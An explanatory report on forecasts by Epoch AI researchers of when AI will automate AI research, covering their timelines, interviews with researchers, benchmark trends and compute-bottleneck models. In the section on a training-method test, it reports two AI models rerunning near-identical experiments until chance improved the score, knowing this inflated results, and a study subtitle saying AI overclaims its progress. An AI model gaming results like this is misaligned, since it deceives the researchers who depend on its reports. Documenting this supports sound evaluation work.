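# Epoch AI researchers on when AI research will be automated, and why some expect it later

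## Who made the forecasts and what they predict

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Forecasters care about it more than about the automation of other work, such as accounting, because AI systems that could do AI research might speed up their own improvement and leave everyone else little time to adjust. One of the main disputes in AI forecasting is whether this will happen soon and whether it would matter as much as many people think.

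Epoch AI is a research institute that measures how capable AI models are and studies where the technology is heading. Between August 2024 and April 2025, people who worked there or had just left produced four works relevant to the dispute over when AI research will be automated.

The earliest source is *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, for which Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities what their work consists of and how much of it AI would take over within five years. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, paid for the study. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), an economic model released in March 2025, simulates an economy in which investment buys more AI, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Ege Erdil started the project and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch,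 coordinated it. The same year, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who also worked on GATE, wrote an Epoch AI essay whose title states its thesis, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu, who had left Epoch by then, talked for about three hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett dispute the view that AI will master AI research well before most office jobs because it is already good at coding and abstract reasoning. On this view, a company could then fill a data centre with AI researchers that find better algorithms. Those algorithms would produce more and smarter AI researchers, so progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added much compute (the computing power used to train AI models, run them and test research ideas). Forecasters call this feedback loop a software-only singularity. It is one route to an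 intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to AI beyond any human expert, driven by AI improving AI. Other work would follow soon after, so Erdil and Barnett summarise the view as AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else".

The Epoch AI researchers who expect automation later attribute some form of the opposing view, that AI will speed up AI research in a feedback loop, to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. This attribution is a little loose, because the remarks they cite are mostly about AI curing diseases, solving energy and speeding up science in general, and a person can believe all of that without believing in the loop. The researchers themselves expect broad automation, with AI doing ordinary work across the whole economy and research as one job among many. Besiroglu told Patel that talk of an intelligence explosion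 is like "calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Horsepower increased greatly, but farming, transport, law and finance changed too.

### The dates

In the interview, Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu when they expected a drop-in remote worker, meaning an AI that can do everything a person can do in a job done on a computer. Erdil said "around 2045". After Erdil clarified that he meant "literally everything" people do remotely, not just most of it, Besiroglu told Patel to take five years, or 20% of the wait, off Erdil's date. That gives 2040 or 2041, since 2045 was twenty years away.

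Under this definition, an AI that can do 95% of remote work has not reached this milestone, and neither has an AI that can do every remote job except one.

The same month, Erdil (2025) explained in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* how he arrived at twenty years. He estimates that jobs people could do from home pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and uses the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia to project when AI revenue will reach that level. This would take seven or eight years if Nvidia's revenue kept multiplying at its past rate, but centuries if it grew by a fixed amount each quarter, as Erdil says it had since early 2023. He expects something in between, and assumes that the growth rate drops by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He concedes that the exact date depends on the 30% figure, but says that allowing for any slowdown leads to a forecast of decades.

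Erdil also checks his forecast against hardware trends. If the price of computation keeps falling on trend for twenty years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres would buy about 10²⁶ operations per second. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would make this around ten times the total for all human brains. He takes that as a reasonable default for when AI's work becomes more economically important than people's.

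Both calculations estimate when AI could be as big, in money or in computation, as the workforce it would replace. But a system might be able to do every remote job years before anyone has built enough chips for it to do them all. Erdil argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, so revenue is probably the most reliable trend available. That seems fair, but it makes 2045 a rather indirect estimate. Erdil is also uncertain about that date, and gives about a 30% chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years.

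In a March 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett used a different milestone, GDP growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, in the United States or perhaps the world. Each gave a median date, by which he thought the milestone as likely as not to have been reached. Erdil said about 35 years, so around 2060, and Barnett said 10 to 15, so between 2035 and 2040. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett said 20 years or slightly more, with much of the extra wait due to factors other than AI's abilities. Even if AI were as good as people at everything and cheap to run, he was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would get that high.

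### What the dates imply for AI research

None of the four works gives a year for AI R&D automation. Owen's interviewees offered five-year outlooks, in which they expected coding and debugging to be automated first. Owen also notes that when surveys ask AI researchers when AI will do all of their tasks, the answers range from years to centuries. GATE treats software research as something society spends money on. Erdil and Barnett's essay is about the order of events. The April interview gives a date for the automation of remote work as a whole.

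Anyone who expects an AI that can do every remote job to arrive in 2045 should still expect full AI R&D automation by 2045 at the latest. AI researchers mostly write code, run experiments on distant machines and read the results. This is remote work, so an AI that can do every remote job can do theirs.

That date is only an upper bound for AI research. The hardest remote job sets the date for "literally everything", so someone could agree with Erdil about 2045 and still think that AI will take over AI research in 2028. But Erdil also doubts that AI research will prove "much easier" to automate than remote work as a whole, because research jobs are messier than they look from outside. With Barnett he goes further and holds that once AI can do the whole of a researcher's job, it will be feasible to automate most other jobs as well. Combined with the 2045 date, this implies a forecast, as of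 April 2025, of full AI R&D automation around the early 2040s. The estimate is rough because he never put a number on "much easier". It also covers only full automation, so AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code long before then without contradicting anything he said.

### How the forecasts have moved

Erdil has twice shortened his forecast for when AI will be able to do any job that could in principle be done remotely. He told Barnett on Epoch AI's March 2025 podcast that he had said 40 years in a written dialogue in November 2023 and would now say 30. A month later he said 20. He doesn't explain the second drop in his essay, and the numbers are most likely rough estimates, offered with a "maybe" in front.

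By November 2026, Erdil had changed his forecast again. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Patel gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040. That phrase usually means AI can do essentially all the work people do, including physical work. If Erdil meant that, he now expects essentially all work to be automated five years sooner than he used to expect for remote work alone. If he meant only remote work, his forecast for it has moved five years earlier.

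| Statement | Who | Milestone | Median | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI able to do any job that could be remote | 40 years | about 2063 |
| March 2025 | Erdil | the same | 30 years | about 2055 |
| March 2025 | Erdil | growth above 5% a year | 35 years | about 2060 |
| March 2025 | Barnett | growth above 5% a year | 10–15 years | 2035–2040 |
| March 2025 | Barnett | growth of 30% a year | 20 years or slightly more | 2045 or later |
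| April 2025 | Erdil | drop-in remote worker, "literally everything" | around 2045 | 2045 |
| April 2025 | Besiroglu | the same | five years or 20% sooner | 2040–2041 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | "full automation" | 2040 | 2040 |

In March 2025, Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way" if all his revisions went in one direction. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias. AI companies' revenue had changed his mind the most. In 2023 he had thought the leading companies might take ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year, and by March 2025 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He had also been too pessimistic about mathematics, though he gave that less weight. Barnett's argument is stronger now, after two further revisions in the same direction. The pattern doesn't prove that 2040 is too late, but a forecaster who is usually surprised in one direction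 should probably move the forecast a bit further that way.

Erdil's odds on a software-only singularity have changed more than his dates. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would be ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. In November 2026 he told Patel that a software-only singularity was "maybe" 10 to 20% likely over the next three years, and described it as something like ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold speed-up. Spread evenly, his odds rose from about 1% a year to between 3.5 and 7% a year, even though the event he described in 2026 was, if anything, more extreme.

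Kokotajlo puts the same three-year chance at over 50%. Unlike Erdil, he also gives a date for the automation of AI R&D itself. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate the research process in 2027, though he says it might take until 2028 or 2029. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on more than he'd thought. He reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo over 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that neither thinks the difference is huge. They agree that either chance is high enough to require a serious plan.

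In April 2025 Besiroglu named some things that would change his mind about long timelines. One was an AI that could download an unfamiliar game from Steam, an online games shop, and play it through to the end. Another was OpenAI reaching something like $500 billion in revenue, though $100 billion would not have changed his mind much. Erdil said at the time that AI still seemed very far from playing a generic Steam game. He now expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is still 2040, so he must think a lot will remain to be done after AI can beat these games.

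### Disagreement inside Epoch, and the authors' interests

Epoch has never had an institute-wide forecast. On the March 2025 podcast, Barnett said that Erdil's forecasts were the slowest in Epoch's internal exercises and that his own were at or near the fastest, close to those of their colleague Anson Ho. Barnett's and Erdil's forecasts differed by a factor of about three. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was faster than Barnett by roughly another factor of three. Barnett and Erdil both expected most of AI's impact to come from AI doing ordinary tasks everywhere, which Barnett called the "standard Epochean view."

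Erdil's two essays appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts the institute does not necessarily endorse. Epoch AI also warns users of GATE that the model's predictions are not meant to represent the institute's forecasts. Erdil wrote that many others at Epoch had much shorter timelines than his. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Ho tried current AI agents on three of his own tasks: rebuilding GATE's web interface, writing an article and publishing one. He gave even odds that AI would manage each of them between late 2027 and early 2029, and thought his job as a whole would last "a handful more years" after that. He therefore expects AI to take over his job, which is research and writing done at a computer and so not far from AI research, around the early 2030s.

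In October 2026, Owen and Lynette Bye published "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" through Epoch AI. Its subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett left Epoch to found Mechanize, which they launched in April 2025, the month of the Patel interview. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) gives the company's long-term goal as "the full automation of valuable work across the economy". Mechanize has so far concentrated on software, building practice environments in which AI agents write code and a grader checks it. Patel is an investor in the company and disclosed this when he published the interview.

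In *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, Dina (August 2026) reported that Google was in talks to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology non-exclusively for more than $1.5 billion. Google completed the deal by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese-language report that relays Business Insider's reporting. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, more than ten Mechanize engineers have reportedly moved there too, and Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. Erdil is also now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

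It is reasonable to consider Erdil and Barnett's commercial interest. Their essay concludes that ordinary work is the lucrative kind to automate, and people who sell that automation benefit if customers believe this. Their long timelines are harder to attribute to self-interest, since a startup that aims to automate every job would presumably prefer to tell investors it will happen soon. Erdil's timelines were also longer in November 2023, well over a year before Mechanize launched.

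## What an AI must be able to do to replace AI researchers

People who disagree about when AI will take over AI research often disagree about what the job involves. AI is already close to doing the job if it is mostly coding. But if the job depends on knowing which ideas are worth pursuing, AI could write excellent code for years without replacing many researchers.

### How researchers describe the job

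The eight people in Owen's study had published at leading AI conferences or had similar experience. Owen asked them open-ended questions and looked for recurring themes. They described their work as a loop of forming a hypothesis, testing it with an experiment and using the results to form the next one. Hypotheses and plans are vital but seem to take fairly little of a project's time. Writing and fixing code takes much longer, even for senior people who also manage others.

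They therefore agreed that engineering would be automated first, but disagreed about how far automation would progress in five years. Two expected AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves) to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate at least half of their current work. Two others expected coding tools to improve but have only a modest effect on research. The other four fell in between, expecting AI assistants to keep improving and be helpful but fully automate few tasks.

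Owen also showed them two sample tests for AI agents. In one, the agent replaces a language model's attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to each other, with a "sparse" version that needs less computation, then trains the model further and measures the result. In the other, it fixes a bug in CUDA code, which runs on Nvidia's chips. Six of the eight said that an AI able to pass tests like these would automate a substantial part of their work. One put that part at 60% of their time, while a sceptic said the AI would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight also doubted that AI would get this good soon.

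They named five obstacles:

- Reliability: when an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.
- Open-ended planning: an instruction such as "get this score from 75% to 80%" leaves the agent to work out how.
- Long-context reasoning: a model that can take in an entire code repository may still make poor use of it.
- Deep reasoning: one researcher's example was finding a way to write chip code that suits both the hardware and the research.
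- Novelty: some training methods work only at very large scale, so there are few earlier examples to learn from.

The full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), lists writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier to automate than choosing a research direction and interpreting results.

Owen recorded a disagreement among eight people, most of whom stressed their low confidence in their predictions, so none of this is an argument for late dates. The two most optimistic look closest to right so far, since agents were already writing code and running their own experiments by 2026.

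By late 2025, researchers disagreed less about whether AI could do the engineering. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI gets good at coding, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. One company researcher said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research).

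Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder. Two thought AI could generate plenty of ideas and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. The company researchers have watched progress up close, which is a reason to listen to them. But as some interviewees pointed out, these companies also attract believers and have investors to impress. Field and colleagues also didn't choose their sample at random. They invited 182 people, some because they had written about AI improving itself, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each view is.

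### Counting the missing capabilities

Erdil and Besiroglu are among those who see major obstacles. Besiroglu gave Patel a way to estimate how long overcoming them will take. Over roughly the previous decade, the compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). During that time AI learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason abstractly, write code and do some mathematics. That is about one major capability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute.

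To match people at remote work, AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act autonomously, and understand images and other media as well as people do. Besiroglu thought AI could scale by perhaps another three or four orders of magnitude before data centres, power and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

The forecast depends heavily on whether one measures the rate of progress in years or in compute. At three years each, three capabilities would take nine years, so AI would have them all by 2034. At that pace, about seven capabilities would have to be missing for automation to arrive in 2045, Erdil's date. If capabilities come with compute instead, three of them would require nine orders of magnitude more compute, and the scaling that remains is enough for only one. Besiroglu relies more on the compute rate because the past pace coincided with a rapid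 scale-up that is getting harder to continue.

But what counts as one capability is a matter of judgment. Besiroglu treats Go, chess and Dota as one, and reasoning, coding and mathematics as maybe another. Someone who counted each of these separately, along with language, would get seven in ten years. They would presumably split up the missing capabilities too, so a finer count wouldn't necessarily give an earlier date. Nobody knows in advance which of the missing capabilities will have the same solution. Coding and mathematics improved together because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, works well for both. Coherence and autonomy might also arrive together.

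Patel made a related objection. Teaching language models to reason had taken only a small fraction of their total compute, and he asked why autonomy would be different. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, because in 2015 nobody had the chips, the data or the large language models to build on. That is true, but those things exist now, so the next step could be easier. Erdil had a better reply. AlphaZero, a system that learned Go and chess from scratch, also looked like the basis for something general, yet people who applied the approach to mathematics didn't get very far. The count is a decent reason to doubt that AI is one advance away from doing every remote job, but it is a weak basis for predicting when AI will do them.

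### Moravec's paradox

Erdil and Besiroglu use Moravec's paradox to explain why a model that beats most programmers at coding contests would still be far from replacing a researcher. The paradox is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers could multiply hundred-digit numbers long before they could do almost anything else that people do.

Besiroglu attributes this to evolution. Chess and advanced mathematics are so recent that evolution has hardly optimised people for them, and machines can therefore overtake us quickly. Evolution has had far longer to optimise movement, perception and the pursuit of goals in a changing environment.

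In people, impressive abilities also tend to come with ordinary ones. An employer can hire a junior programmer based on contest results because someone who does well in contests can usually also follow vague instructions and remember last week's decisions. An AI that does well in contests might not be able to do those things. Erdil's example was Claude, Anthropic's model, which got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon while playing *Pokémon Red*, even though it could probably have told a player how to get out.

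Patel objected that long-term planning is also fairly recent in evolution, since it is much of what separates people from other animals. By Besiroglu's logic, AI should pick it up fast, as it did chess. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead largely because language and culture let them learn from each other. If Erdil is right, AI lacks an ability that is old and hard to reproduce.

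The paradox also isn't clear evidence that AI research in particular will be automated late. Compared with most jobs, AI research involves a lot of code and mathematics and very little physical skill. This suggests that AI will take it over relatively early, even if the remaining parts are harder than they look.

### Whether ordinary jobs will go first

Erdil and Barnett predict the opposite order in their Epoch AI essay. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do, as listed in O\*NET, an American survey of occupations, and judged which ones need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic or mathematics. Only six did, including writing articles, applying for grants and teaching, and just one of the six was among the five most important tasks. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, complex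 use of a computer, or physical presence. It classified much of the work as needing more than abstract reasoning.

Some Epoch AI researchers conclude that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work, across many industries, before it has all the skills to take over research.

This is fairly convincing for medicine but much less so for AI research, which needs no wet laboratory. At least three of the eight tasks that failed the test involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory instruments, and AI researchers have no equivalent of these. They do have to use computers in complicated ways, work with colleagues and keep long projects on track, but so do many office workers. At most, the exercise suggests that AI will automate AI research and office work at about the same time. A list of what AI researchers do would be a better test, and Epoch AI has since published a proposal along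 these lines, Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

AI research might also be automated first because its results are easier to measure. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers can score a new training method by how well the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen. An AI can practise against such a score. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, replies that most of the work lies in defining a measure that an AI can't game. Both points seem right, and they suggest that AI will take over optimising known measures well before it can be trusted to choose them.

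So far, AI has automated coding faster than most other office work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from the institute's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. Erdil and Barnett expected widespread automation of ordinary work to come before the full takeover of research. That hasn't happened yet, while AI has already taken over a good deal of the coding in AI research. This doesn't refute their prediction, which concerns the full takeover.

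### What AI can do as of late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of METR's tasks involve software. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and in April Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that it was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) instead report up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

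One researcher that Field and colleagues interviewed suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours. If the trend holds, public models will reach that in about two more months.

However, single measurements are noisy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had measured about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The forecast ended up close to METR's November figure, though the tasks had changed.

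Erdil anticipated the main objection to these results in 2025, when he said that METR's tasks had to be compact and have clear measures of success, unlike the problems AI researchers work on. METR has since added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

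Real work inside AI companies also seems to be harder for AI than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. This supports Erdil's complaint, although part of the gap could come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements.

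AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved their forecasts for full automation earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate very well. Even a true doubling wouldn't show that AI can do the whole job, because research would also go about twice as fast if AI did half of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed.

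#### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested the whole research process more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time for experiments and no internet access.

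By a generous estimate, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. Owen and Bye estimated 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, even though their reasoning included the fact that this would inflate the results. A person would have had to check all their work, which is the reliability problem Owen's interviewees had described two years earlier.

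Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only problem. However, this was a single task, and it compared AI with a human success good enough to publish. Many capable researchers would probably fail to invent an equally good method when asked.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found something similar when they tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. These tests suggest that AI has largely overcome the engineering obstacles that Owen's interviewees worried about in 2024, but not yet the obstacles that involve judgement and reliability.

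#### New ideas in mathematics

AI progress has clearly made one of Erdil's claims out of date. In April 2025 he said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that would interest a mathematician even slightly. Besiroglu thought the models, then six months old, had been around long enough to produce one.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time, contrary to a well-known hypothesis. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that the model had no human input. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

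The algorithm in particular is hard to dismiss as recall of existing knowledge, though one could object that people had posed all of these problems and that a proof is not a new concept. AI seems able to have original ideas, at least where it can check them. Ideas in AI research are harder to check, because testing one takes an experiment and the results can mislead.

#### The signs named in advance

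AI has nearly reached the first sign Besiroglu named, finishing an unfamiliar video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. But that game has been out for years, and people have written a great deal about it. As of November 2026, Patel still counted people's speed at mastering unfamiliar games among their main advantages over AI.

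Besiroglu's other sign was $500 billion in revenue for OpenAI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. That was faster than most forecasters expected, but OpenAI's revenue would still need to grow at least fivefold. Revenue is a poor test of whether AI can replace AI researchers, since a company could automate its own research long before its customers paid it that much.

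## Whether a shortage of compute would hold automated researchers back

An AI that could do everything an AI researcher does would still have to test its ideas, and tests use compute. If compute limits progress, a company could automate its whole research staff and still make progress only a few times faster. In November 2026 Erdil told Patel that he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a software-only singularity is, which would require a much larger speedup.

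### How the loop would work

In a software-only singularity, a company first runs many copies of an AI researcher on the chips it already owns. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, predicts orders of magnitude more copies than there are leading human AI researchers. The copies make AI software more efficient, for example with new architectures or faster low-level code, so the same chips can then run more or smarter copies.

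Patel pointed out in April 2025 that better software also makes experiments cheaper. Besiroglu thought that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become maybe a hundred times cheaper since GPT-4 came out, so these gains can be large.

Progress can keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips only if the research workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. The extra researchers also have to make progress without a matching increase in experiments.

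### Returns to research effort

Epoch AI had studied how quickly ideas get harder to find before Erdil and Barnett wrote their essay. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results of a longer paper, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and uses a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves. λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

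Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

For example, take λ = 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first, which is why people call this a singularity, though in reality something would stop it. If r is 0.83, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, even though AI is doing all the research.

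The figure of 0.83 is Epoch AI's estimate for Stockfish, a chess program, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI trusts this estimate most because Stockfish's developers measure how much each change improves the program. But the estimate measures effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes, and tests take compute as well as thought. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimates were above 1. Each of these estimates relies on a single average growth rate and a count of authors, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1.

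In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett conclude from this work that a software-only singularity is "about as likely as not" if research effort is the only input. Newer estimates are more favourable to the loop. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If these hold up, diminishing returns alone probably wouldn't stop the loop, so it matters more whether the need for experiments would.

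### When experiments can't keep up

Erdil and Barnett think that progress takes both effort and the data that experiments produce, and that more of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. Erdil compared this to an army with excellent leadership but only 100 soldiers. Economists often describe such cases with this formula:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is research effort, K is compute for experiments, and a is the weight on effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. If σ is 1 or more, enough effort can raise output without limit.

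K leaves out other uses of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running AI researchers and the compute for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks.

Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so as an example they use 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. This makes ρ about −0.43. Suppose that a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If effort rises tenfold and the other input stays at 1, L^ρ falls to about 0.37. The average of 0.37 and 1 is 0.69, and raising that to the power 1/ρ gives an output of 2.4.

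| Research effort | Compute for experiments | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.7 |
| unlimited | 1 | about 5 |

This is only an illustration. Nobody measured 0.7 in AI research, and the equal weights are an assumption too.

The essay goes further and says that with σ at 0.7 a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. The table alone doesn't establish this, since research at five times the normal speed could go on for a long time. The claim also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, progress would fall back to its original rate once efficiency had risen about sevenfold, even with unlimited research effort. With r = 1.9, that would happen after a rise of about twentyfold. The claim is therefore plausible for the older estimates of r, but not for the highest of the newer ones.

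### Evidence that compute matters

Besiroglu gave Patel several reasons to think AI research depends heavily on compute. Traditional software has improved by roughly 30% a year, about as fast as hardware. AI software improved at a similar rate until deep learning took off, then sped up just as companies began using much more compute. Erdil and Barnett estimate that AI software and the compute used for it are now each growing three- to fourfold a year.

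Besiroglu added that new algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and that many of the major ones make better use of hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made better use of parallel computation, and FlashAttention made a central part of the transformer run more efficiently.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Growing investment in AI would pay for both more chips and more researchers, so software could improve as compute grows without one causing the other. Laboratories with many chips can also afford the best researchers. FlashAttention is arguably evidence that a shortage of compute wouldn't hold researchers back, because its inventors got more out of existing chips by thinking harder.

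Patel objected that OpenAI had beaten Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that when research needs both effort and compute, either can be the bottleneck, and a badly run laboratory will waste its chips. This is a good answer, but it also means that we can learn little about σ by comparing laboratories. Whether compute would hold automated researchers back depends on how much progress speeds up when effort grows by orders of magnitude and compute hardly grows, and nobody has observed that.

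#### Asking the researchers

Patel suggested asking AI researchers instead. Kokotajlo had informally asked some how much progress they would make with one thirtieth of their compute, and they said about a third as much as usual. He chose one thirtieth because automated researchers might think 30 times as fast as people, which would leave them a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. If they made a third of the usual progress in each of those hours, research would go ten times as fast.

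In the illustration above, the same cut in compute leaves only about a tenth of the usual progress, so research would go about three times as fast.

But the survey doesn't rule out a σ of 0.7, because the formula also gives a third if the weight on compute drops from 0.5 to about 0.18. The maximum speed-up would then be about fifty times instead of five. So the weights matter as much as the elasticity, and the essay doesn't estimate them for AI research.

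Erdil responded to the survey by distinguishing a cut in one researcher's compute from a cut across the whole industry. A researcher who loses most of their chips can still use what better-equipped colleagues and competitors discover, but if everyone lost their chips at once, there would be far fewer discoveries to use. This seems right, and suggests that the researchers' answer is too optimistic. Besiroglu also distrusts what researchers say about their own work, because they like to credit a clever idea rather than the experiments behind it.

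Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a more extreme case. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, giving 900 times the research effort while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

Most of the interviewees said the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint, but they still guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. The illustration gives a speedup of about 4.5 times for the same increase in effort. That is well within their range, so these interviews don't settle much either.

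### Whether AI research is like manufacturing

Forethought researcher Tom Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses the same formula and gets a maximum speed-up of six times rather than five because he rounds ρ to −0.4. He finds a sixfold limit implausibly low. He argues that a company with unlimited superhuman researchers could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every piece of its software, and that a washing machine factory has fewer opportunities of this kind.

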